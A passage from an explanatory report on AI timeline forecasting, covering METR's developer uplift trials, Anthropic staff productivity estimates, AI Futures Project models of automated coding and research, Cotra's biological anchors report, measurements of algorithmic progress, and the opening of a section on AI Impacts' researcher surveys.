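|---|---|---|---|
| All 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
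| 10 returning, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| 47 new, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so they don't establish on their own that AI helped. METR still thinks it probably did, and that the true uplift was higher than these figures, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

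This effect can be large. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI makes 70 of them 1.1 times as fast and the other 30 five times as fast, so all 100 take about 70 hours and the true uplift is 1.4x. If the developer leaves the 30 tasks out of the trial, it will measure an uplift of 1.1x.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more of the people who disliked working without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change since early 2025.

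Every alternative design that METR considers has a drawback. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which tasks to include, but the tasks would no longer be their real work. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout the study would remove their reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join. These problems will get worse as the tools improve, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI are the first to drop out.

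### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic asks its employees to estimate how much AI speeds up their work, and their estimates have risen quickly. In September 2025, the median estimate was 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5, among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In April 2026, the geometric mean in a survey about Claude Mythos Preview was 4x. The Indian Express reports that by October, staff using the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

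METR gave the October answers little weight because, according to Infobae, respondents had put little effort into them and a gain for one employee does not mean an equal gain for the company.

The developers in METR's first trial overstated AI's effect by a factor of about 1.4. Correcting for the same factor would only reduce 12x to about 8x, still far above what any trial has found, so misjudging time is probably not the main problem. People may also be counting work they would never have done by hand. A researcher who makes twelve times as many charts and small scripts could honestly report 12x, even if most of them had little value. Some developers in METR's second trial said they took on different tasks when they had AI agents, so time saved on those tasks is a poor measure of value gained.

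In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt disputes the April figure. He guesses, with low confidence, that the speed-up is about 1.55x for all research staff and 1.75x for research engineering. He thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the question in some detail would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. If 4x were true, his median wait for an Automated Coder would fall from 4 years to about 1.3.

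Developer speed-up can also be estimated from records of output, without asking developers. Thomas Kwa (2026), who led METR's work on time horizons, starts from Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't imply that research sped up eightfold. Kwa found that researchers' uplift was above 2x in all the standard economic models he tried, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

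In one common economic model, if coding makes up a share $s$ of research and the proportion of time people spend on each activity stays the same, multiplying code output by 8 multiplies research output by $8^s$. That gives 2x if coding is a third of the work and 2.8x if it is half. If each line were worth only half as much as before, useful code output would rise fourfold and the results would be 1.6x and 2x. Anthropic says the eightfold rise overstates the productivity gain, so each line is probably worth somewhat less than before. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own and notes that others at METR disagree.

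### A forecast with three inputs

The AI Futures Project turned such estimates into dates in August 2026. Its target was the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading company would sooner keep than its human programmers. The group's simplest model starts from the fact that an uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the contribution of AI is the uplift minus 1. The model assumes that this excess doubles at a fixed interval $d$:

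$$U(t) - 1 = (U_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

Here $U_0$ is the present uplift. If $U^*$ is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, the wait is

$$T = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1}\right)$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three forecasters, chose 2x for the present coding uplift, 5 months for the doubling time and 20x for the Automated Coder. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes $\log_2(19) \approx 4.25$ doublings, or about 21 months, and Lifland and colleagues accordingly give May 2028 as the model's result. The table changes one input at a time and counts from August 2026:

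| Inputs | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians (2x, 5 months, 20x) | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 10 months | 4.25 | 42 | early 2030 |
| Automated Coder at 10x | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
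| Automated Coder at 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The threshold matters least, since even 32x, the median in the group's full model, delays the forecast by only about four months. The present uplift matters more because estimates of it vary so widely. Kokotajlo treated the 1.04x from METR's second trial as roughly a lower bound and gave weight to the 4x from Anthropic's survey. The forecast dates for the Automated Coder under these two values are more than two and a half years apart.

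The forecast is more sensitive to a proportional error in the doubling time $d$ than to the same error in the other two inputs, because $d$ multiplies the whole wait. Halving the present excess adds one doubling, or 5 months, while doubling $d$ adds 21 months. The doubling time is also the least well measured of the three inputs, because estimating it requires two reliable, comparable measurements of uplift, which nobody has.

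The AI Futures Project derived this doubling time from Anthropic's surveys. As the speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x, the excess over 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings. Over seven months, that would mean a doubling time of two months. But Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, so the group used the date when the trend would have reached a model that good. This extended the period to a little over a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised it to 5 months in deference to colleagues who thought the speed-up was growing more slowly.

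The two figures aren't closely comparable, because the first is a median for heavy users and the second is a geometric mean from another survey. Employees may also exaggerate. If they always overstate the excess over 1x by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change, a point the group relied on. But employees may well exaggerate more when surveyed about an impressive new model than about an ordinary release. If the 1.25x was right and the true figure in April was Greenblatt's 1.75x for research engineering, the excess only tripled, the doubling time is about 8 months, and the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2029 instead of May 2028.

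The forecasters acknowledge that they lack good data. In a review of its earlier predictions, the AI Futures Project said that METR's first trial had led it to lower its estimate of uplift in early 2025. It put uplift in late 2025 at about the level it had previously assumed for the start of the year.

### Whether 20x means that the programmers can go

One reader of the August update questioned the threshold. However much AI speeds up human programmers, a company can't dismiss them if its AI achieves nothing without them. Suppose AI does 95% of coding work instantly and people do the other 5% at their old speed. Uplift is then 1/0.05, or 20x. If the company dismissed its programmers, that 5% would remain undone and it might ship no working software.

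The group's full model addresses part of this objection. It tracks the share of coding tasks that AI can do as capability rises, and assumes this share eventually reaches 100%. The present uplift and its doubling time then determine how much more capable AI has to become before it can do all the tasks. But uplift measurements only describe the tasks AI has taken over so far, so the model has to assume how hard the last few will be. If those are much harder than the rest, uplift could stay near 20x for a long time.

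The model also includes changes in computing power and in the number of researchers, and its doubling time shortens as the Automated Coder approaches. Each forecaster then adjusted the model's result by judgement. In August they gave these dates, on the assumption that development goes as fast as the technology allows:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
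| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland set his dates later than the model's, partly to allow for mistakes in it. He had done the same with the group's previous model, which predicted a similar but somewhat stronger milestone for December 2028. In hindsight, he thought his own median of 2030 looked better. He also expected a shortage of training data to slow progress more than the model assumes. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

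### Faster workers and faster progress

Even a perfect measurement of uplift would not give the rate of AI progress. Suppose one round of research takes ten days: four to write code, two to plan and interpret, and four for computers to run the experiment. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the round takes seven days and research goes about 1.4 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the round would still take six days, so research would go at most about 1.7 times as fast.

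Researchers can adapt, for instance by preparing several experiments while one is running, but those experiments compete for the same computers. Progress also comes from training on more computing power each year, which faster programming doesn't increase. Speeding up the staff by a given amount therefore speeds up progress by less.

Greenblatt's best guess in the Redwood Research post was that if AI made everyone's work 4 times as fast, progress would go 1.75 times as fast. A simple rule that roughly reproduces this figure is to raise the labour speed-up to the power 0.4. It also reproduces the conversion of 1.6x into about 1.2x that Todd used when he looked at Anthropic's jump in the spring. The rule gives these values:

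| Speed-up of labour | Where the figure comes from | Speed-up of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | Greenblatt's guess | 1.2x |
| 4x | Anthropic's survey, April 2026 | 1.7x |
| 12x | Anthropic's staff polls, October 2026 | 2.7x |

For progress to be 1.7 times as fast, labour must be about 3.8 times as fast. The exponent is uncertain, and it probably falls at high speed-ups, because computing power limits research more once labour is no longer the constraint. With a lower exponent, a large self-reported uplift implies less additional progress.

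### The November update

METR's assessment of Anthropic gave the AI Futures Project a figure for how much AI speeds up progress, rather than labour. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, as calculated earlier. Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adopted this 1.7x as the AI-attributable acceleration, the part of the faster pace that comes from using AI in AI research.

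Even the most aggressive version of AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7x or more by November 2026. The group had designed the model to be cautious about such speed-ups. It forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor, in large part because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point.

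Kokotajlo's August inputs suggest why 1.7x was so far above the model's forecast. They put coding uplift at 2x, with the excess over 1x doubling every 5 months. That excess would grow from 1 to about 1.5 in three months, so coding uplift in November would be about 2.5x. Even if AI also sped up all other research work by 2.5x, the rule above would give progress of only about 1.4x. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake in both its inputs and its structure but reached no firm conclusion.

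The mistake may also be smaller than it appears, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3x or 3x. With AI's share at 80%, these correspond to accelerations from AI of about 1.2x and 2.1x. If the pace has doubled but AI accounts for only half of the increase, the acceleration from AI is 1.3x. Values at the lower end were probably not very unlikely under the model.

The November update also has a new target, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This differs from the Automated Coder, which concerns only programming, so the November dates don't directly replace the August ones. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to *Quickly,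 There’s No Time*. They also give a 35% to 65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028.

They tried several methods, some of which depend on research taste, the ability to choose good ideas and experiments:

| Method | Main evidence | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | Recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
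| Extend labour uplift exponentially | Self-reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels of research tasks | Anthropic's published chart | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | Self-reports, or an assumption that automation began within the past year | December or July 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Assumes that AI research can speed itself up through software alone | Sometime in 2027 |
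| Keep only the full model's runs that match 1.7x in November | METR's judgement | February 2027 |

The last result gives the earliest date because the runs that reach 1.7x usually already have AI with unusually good research taste, and they include the further speed-up that such AI brings. Keeping only runs in which the acceleration had been 1.2x in May gives later dates, since most runs that reach 1.7x are growing faster than that.

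### Extrapolating Anthropic's automation levels

Measuring how much of the work AI does avoids relying on people's estimates of their own speed. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which sorts its research work by how much of it Claude does. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Lifland and colleagues' extrapolation of Anthropic's chart reaches a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. Todd, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation by the end of that year is plausible.

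The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% to 26% in six months reaches half of the work in February 2027 and all of it in early 2028. An S-shaped curve is at least as reasonable, because a share can't exceed 100%. An S-shaped curve through the same two points passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% in February 2027. The chart contains more information than these two points, but it covers a short period.

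The index also has weaknesses. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a change in how they rate it could look like a change in automation. The share of work Claude does is also a poor measure of that work's value, and if Claude takes over the easiest quarter first, the next quarter will be harder. Even if Claude led all of the work under supervision, that would not make it a Superhuman AI Researcher, because its supervisors might still be catching errors that would ruin the results.

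Epoch AI has made a first attempt at an outside version, which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The list comes from a literature review and brainstorming, and Epoch presents it as a draft for others to correct. If researchers applied the same list at several companies, they could check whether Anthropic's trend holds elsewhere.

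*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies record how researchers divide their time, how many researchers they employ and how much they spend on computing compared with staff. It also recommends staff surveys and trials that compare people and AI, though the trials take much more effort. Chan and colleagues consider these measures most useful together. If surveys show an uplift of 12x but researchers still spend as much of their week writing code as before, one of the two figures is wrong.

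### Do several methods make the forecast safer?

In August the AI Futures Project forecast the date of the Automated Coder from uplift, time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took the agreement as some reason for confidence. He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they implied, so in that sense the three answers were independent.

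They were less independent than that suggests, because the three methods differ only in how they set the capability that an Automated Coder needs. All three use the same model of how fast capability rises, so an error in that model shifts all three dates together. The same person also chose every input, including the uplift, the time horizon and the revenue at which the milestone would arrive, none of which anyone has observed. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

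Kokotajlo added a fourth check, which compares events with *AI 2027*, the scenario the group published in April 2025. In the scenario, the Automated Coder arrives 1.75 years after publication. In August the group estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the wait becomes 1.75/0.75, or about 2.3 years, which puts the Automated Coder in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. But the comparison includes uplift and relies on a scenario by largely the same people, so it repeats some of the evidence in the other methods.

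The November methods share even more. Nearly all of them use METR's assessment, Anthropic's staff surveys or Anthropic's ratings of its own work, and METR's assessment drew partly on those surveys too. If five estimates have errors that correlate at 0.8 (an invented figure), together they contain about as much information as

$$\frac{5}{1 + 4 \times 0.8} \approx 1.2$$

independent estimates. Agreement among the November methods therefore shows mainly that the conclusion doesn't depend on one particular way of extending the data. It does little to rule out that Anthropic's staff overrate their tools or that METR misjudged the share due to AI. Evidence of a similar acceleration at another company would add more than a seventh way of extending Anthropic's figures.

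Evidence from outside Anthropic is less dramatic. In Ramez Naam's comparison, OpenAI's horizons on real research work grew more slowly than METR's chart implies. This measures what the models can do, not how much faster OpenAI's research goes. Still, the comparison deserves more weight than four months of data would otherwise get, because it is based on another company's work and doesn't depend on Anthropic's surveys.

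The forecasters' own record on uplift is another reason for caution. *Second Thoughts* notes that in an earlier comparison with *AI 2027*, uplift had reached only 17% of what they had predicted for that point, partly because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting level. In November they put the acceleration attributable to AI five months ahead of the scenario. Some of this change reflects faster progress, but much of it comes from replacing surveys and subjective estimates of uplift with METR's judgement of progress. Because a change of source can move the measure from far behind schedule to ahead of it, extrapolations from it need very wide margins of error.

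Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have shortened their timelines months earlier, but he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he warns that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly alter when later milestones arrive. Without a deliberate slowdown, though, he would be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

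## Forecasting from computing power: the biological anchors report and its record

Computing power is easier to measure than developer speed-up, and it has grown along with AI capability for more than a decade. Some forecasters therefore estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that reaches a given milestone, then work out when an AI developer could afford it.

The best-known forecast based on computing power is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Epoch AI's summary of the report describes as AI that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

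### When supply meets demand

Cotra first estimated the computation needed to train a transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. She measured it in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra then projected how much computation a developer could afford in each later year. Her forecast is the date when a developer could first afford the required amount.

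Better algorithms also bring that date closer, because they achieve the same result with less computation. Forecasters account for them with effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. If algorithms have become nine times as efficient since 2024, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 terms. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the wait in years is

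$$T = \frac{\log(\text{required} / \text{available})}{\log(\text{yearly growth})}$$

In this invented example, the milestone requires a million times today's effective compute, and training computation grows 5x a year:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Years until the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5x | 8.6 |
| 3x | 15x | 5.1 |
| 6x | 30x | 4.1 |

When growth is fast, an error in the size of the gap changes the formula's forecast only slightly. If the true requirement were a thousand times higher, the forecast date in the middle row would be only two and a half years later.

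### Six guesses at the required amount

Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and tried to estimate how much computation had gone into producing it. She counted this computation in several ways, which she called anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ in 32 years. Cotra's median for this anchor is ten thousand times higher, partly because human-made things are generally less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor is the amount of computation performed by the nervous systems of our ancestors since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of these animals lived at any one time and that each performed about as much computation as a nematode worm. Together they would have performed about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a second,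 or roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP over a billion years.

The other four anchors start from the size of the AI:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in a second. Cotra put $F$ at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. $P$ is the model's number of parameters, or adjustable values, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of pieces of feedback needed to train it, which rises with $P$.

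$H$ is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This is about one subjective second for a model learning to predict the next word, but it might be months for a model learning to master new skills. METR's time horizon instead measures the length of task that a finished model can complete, which could be long even if all the model's training feedback came within seconds.

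Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible for $H$ and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. With $F$ at 10¹⁶ and, for illustration, 3 × 10¹⁴ pieces of feedback, a horizon of one second gives 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A horizon of 10⁷ seconds, nearly four months, gives 3 × 10³⁷. The table combines the medians from Epoch AI's summary with Cotra's own weights:

| Anchor | Main assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
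|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns about as efficiently as a growing person | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with slow feedback | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
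| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

Cotra acknowledged that the weights rest on intuitions that differ from person to person. She thought there was about an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough, but could see how someone might say one in three. She also lowered the probability that amounts companies could already afford would be enough. DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP, and if that were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. This correction removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

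On the supply side, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for the same performance every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, up to a cap of 1% of the largest country's GDP. Together, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5x a year. She estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

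### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best model of 2012, and recorded how much computing power each needed. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computing power than AlexNet, an improvement of about 1.7x a year.

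Cotra assumed a slower rate, equivalent to about 1.3x a year. She suspected that progress on narrow benchmarks would overstate progress towards a transformative AI, because large groups of researchers can work on such benchmarks directly. In a passage Alexander quotes, she said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model.

Later estimates for language models are higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8x improvement a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3x from falling prices, looking only at open models to control for the effects of competition and dividing out the decline in hardware prices. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4x in 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*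 (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates about 3.5x, using families of models that share the same algorithms but differ in training computation.

The ECI offers another route, since its scale doesn't depend on training computation. Ho and colleagues describe the estimates they obtained from their scores as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. To see why such estimates are uncertain, suppose that the index rises 14 points a year while training computation grows 5x. We first subtract the points that the extra computation would have brought without better algorithms, then convert the rest into an equivalent amount of computation. The figures in the first column are invented:

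| Points gained from tenfold computation, same algorithms | Points a year from computation | Points a year from algorithms | Implied algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 2.9x a year |
| 8 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 11x a year |
| 5.7 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 57x a year |

All three rows fit the same trend in the index. If computation alone raises the index less, algorithms must account for more of the rise, and matching each point they add would take more computation.

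Estimates also differ because they measure different things. The highest, about 60x a year, measure how much less computation a later developer needs to match a level of capability that someone else has already reached. Later developers can train on the output of stronger models, but this doesn't help a developer trying to surpass those models, so these estimates are a poor guide to how fast the frontier will advance. Alexander notes that measured progress also varies by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one.

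Finally, the data come from models that companies chose to build. If developers with better algorithms also tend to use more computation, a statistical fit will attribute some of the gains from algorithms to computation and underestimate algorithmic progress. If they tend to use less, the fit will overestimate it. These problems directly affect forecasts. If algorithmic progress were 60x a year, the millionfold gap in the earlier example would close in 2.4 years instead of 5.1. Because of such problems, Epoch AI calls software progress the least understood driver of AI progress.

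### How the forecast has held up

Cotra's original median now looks much too late. According to Alexander, serious discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. One reason was that she had lowered her threshold to an AI that could automate most AI research, because it could soon produce the more capable systems she originally had in mind. She also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of almost ten. At her assumed growth rate, that correction alone brings the date forward by about two and a half years.

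In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that accounts for AI's contribution to AI research. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), it uses Cotra's method to estimate the required computation but divides AI research into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of these tasks, which speeds up research. Algorithms then improve faster, so effective compute grows faster too. A key input is the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of tasks and one that can do them all. Including this feedback moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

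In 2025, John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against data Epoch AI had collected, and Alexander applies most of the results to Cotra's report too. Both forecasters were close on spending growth and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the data centre boom. They ignored growth in the length of training runs. Their largest error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when the measured figure was about 200%, or 3x. By Epoch's figures, effective compute grows 10.7x a year, which combines 3.6x growth in computation with algorithmic progress.

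By a rough calculation, effective compute growing 10.7x a year from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in mid-2020 would reach the median of the short-horizon anchor in 2029, the medium-horizon one in 2031, the long-horizon one in 2034 and the evolution anchor around the end of 2037. The midpoint of Cotra's weights lies in the medium-horizon anchor, so combining her anchors with the measured growth gives a date in the early 2030s, about twenty years before her forecast. Sarma and colleagues similarly report that models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s.

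The calculation suggests that the growth rate caused most of the error in the date, but it doesn't confirm the anchors. It also puts effective compute past the lifetime anchor's median in 2025, when there was still no transformative AI, and this counts slightly against that anchor. Alexander thinks the anchors fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go, but this is an impression that nobody has a way to measure. Cotra's framework implied that the models of 2020 were somewhat more capable than bees and substantially less capable than mice, and claims like that are hard to test.

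### Setting the requirement without Cotra's anchors

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, estimates the required training computation from how well language models imitate human writing. The models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and their errors shrink in a regular way as training computation grows. As a model improves, a judge has to read more of its output to tell that a person didn't write it. If even an ideal judge can't tell after reading something as long as a scientific paper, the model can presumably do the work of writing one.

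Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's avoidable error per token (a word or piece of a word), measured in natural logarithms. A judge who wants to be sure at odds of $R$ to 1 has to read about

$$n = \frac{\ln R}{\varepsilon}$$

tokens. For odds of 100 to 1 and an error of 0.01, that is 460 tokens. To pass for human over a text ten times as long, the model has to cut its error tenfold. If error falls with the 0.15 power of computation, this takes about five million times as much computation (the numbers are again only illustrative).

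The result is best read as an upper bound, since an AI can do a job well without writing exactly as a person would, and real judges are far from ideal. The approach replaces guesses about biology with patterns measured in training. But it still requires a guess about the length of text the model must be able to imitate, and text may be a poor proxy for work that involves more than writing.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, gives a more general defence of reasoning from the difficulty of tasks. He accepts that trends are often the better guide for tasks that AI already does with some competence, but argues that they fail for tasks it can't do at all, because there is no trend to extend. For example, Andrew Ng's 2016 list of AI's abilities didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions, so someone who extrapolated from it would have missed most of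 what mattered nine years later.

Erdil uses the brain to estimate what would be sufficient for a network to match a person on such tasks: 10¹⁵ FLOP a second while running, 10²⁴ FLOP of training, the data a person sees in a lifetime, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. For most tasks, developers can already supply the first three but not the algorithm. Evolution produced one using at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP, a limit Erdil bases on thermodynamics.

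He then assumes that the computation needed to find a good enough algorithm is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between the amount used so far and 10⁴⁵ FLOP. If developers have used 10³⁰ FLOP and their total grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover 3 of the 15 remaining orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of finding one by then. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the reasoning, but thinks the true probability is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training. The even spread is a convenient assumption, and a forecaster who expected the search to be much easier or much harder than evolution's would get a very different number.

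### What the method can bound

The medians of Cotra's anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude, from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt that biology is useful for estimating how much computation transformative AI requires. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard, but defends the report in a post titled *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

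The arithmetic partly supports him. Effective compute takes about 33 years to cross the whole range if it grows 2.5x a year, but less than 13 if it grows 10.7x. When growth is fast, even a huge uncertainty about how much compute is required leaves only moderate uncertainty about the date. Epoch AI adds that training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force path, so the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. The bound could fail if regulation or other obstacles cause delays, or if growth slows before effective compute reaches the required level.

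Growth in computation has to slow at some point. If the largest training run costs $1 billion and spending on such runs grows 2.5x a year, the cost of the largest run would pass 1% of US GDP, about $300 billion, in a little over six years. After that, computation could grow only about as fast as chips become cheaper and the economy expands. Shortages of electricity, chip factories or training data could slow growth sooner.

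A slowdown would probably affect algorithms as well, because researchers need computation to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues model this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the efficiency of algorithms and $E$ is the computation used for experiments. A positive $\beta$ means that ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve, so progress continues at the same pace only if $E$ keeps growing. In the long run, the growth rate of $A$ is $\lambda/\beta$ times that of $E$. If time horizons also follow a power of effective compute, their growth rate is proportional to that of total computation, so if computation grows half as fast, time horizons do too.

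In the invented example, this means that a slowdown in computation growth causes a much longer delay. If that growth falls from 5x to 2x a year and algorithms still improve 3x a year, the millionfold gap closes in 7.7 years. If algorithmic progress also slows in proportion, to about 1.6x a year, the gap takes about 12 years to close.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. In both, time horizons rose with training computation at roughly the same slope over about four orders of magnitude. The researchers don't consider this decisive, because they had only two families and the curve flattened somewhat at the top. They then used OpenAI's projections, in which growth in computation slows from about 2028. They forecast a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the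 delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

These delays depend on assuming that computation is the only input that limits algorithmic research. Including human researchers as a second input changes little. If their number grows 1.6x a year, halving the growth of computation cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model rules out the possibility that AI systems do so much of the research that algorithms improve rapidly without more computation. METR concluded that faster growth in computation did not cause Anthropic's recent speed-up, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously, although Anthropic's researchers still had more and more computation for their experiments.

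## Asking experts: surveys and forecasting panels

A forecaster who uses computing power or a capability index to date a milestone has to guess what level the milestone requires. Expert elicitation, the structured collection of probability judgements, avoids this step by asking knowledgeable people when they expect the milestone. Their answers can take into account things that no index includes, such as how research is going in their own field or whether governments are likely to intervene. But nobody can check the reasoning behind a date given without explanation, and small changes in the question can shift the answer by decades.

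### How AI Impacts surveys researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the 2023 survey, the largest of the four. The team wrote to everyone they could contact who had recently published in one of six leading conferences and journals, about 20,000 people. About 15% of them (2,778) took part.

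AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey explains how the team tried to get a representative sample. They paid respondents, sent many reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to take part. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, which let the team compare different wordings. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

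### From three probabilities to one curve

For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The researchers fit a gamma distribution to these answers to get a probability for every year. Its cumulative curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers set its shape and time scale. Two numbers usually aren't enough to make the curve pass through all three points exactly, so the fitted 50% date may differ slightly from the one the respondent gave.

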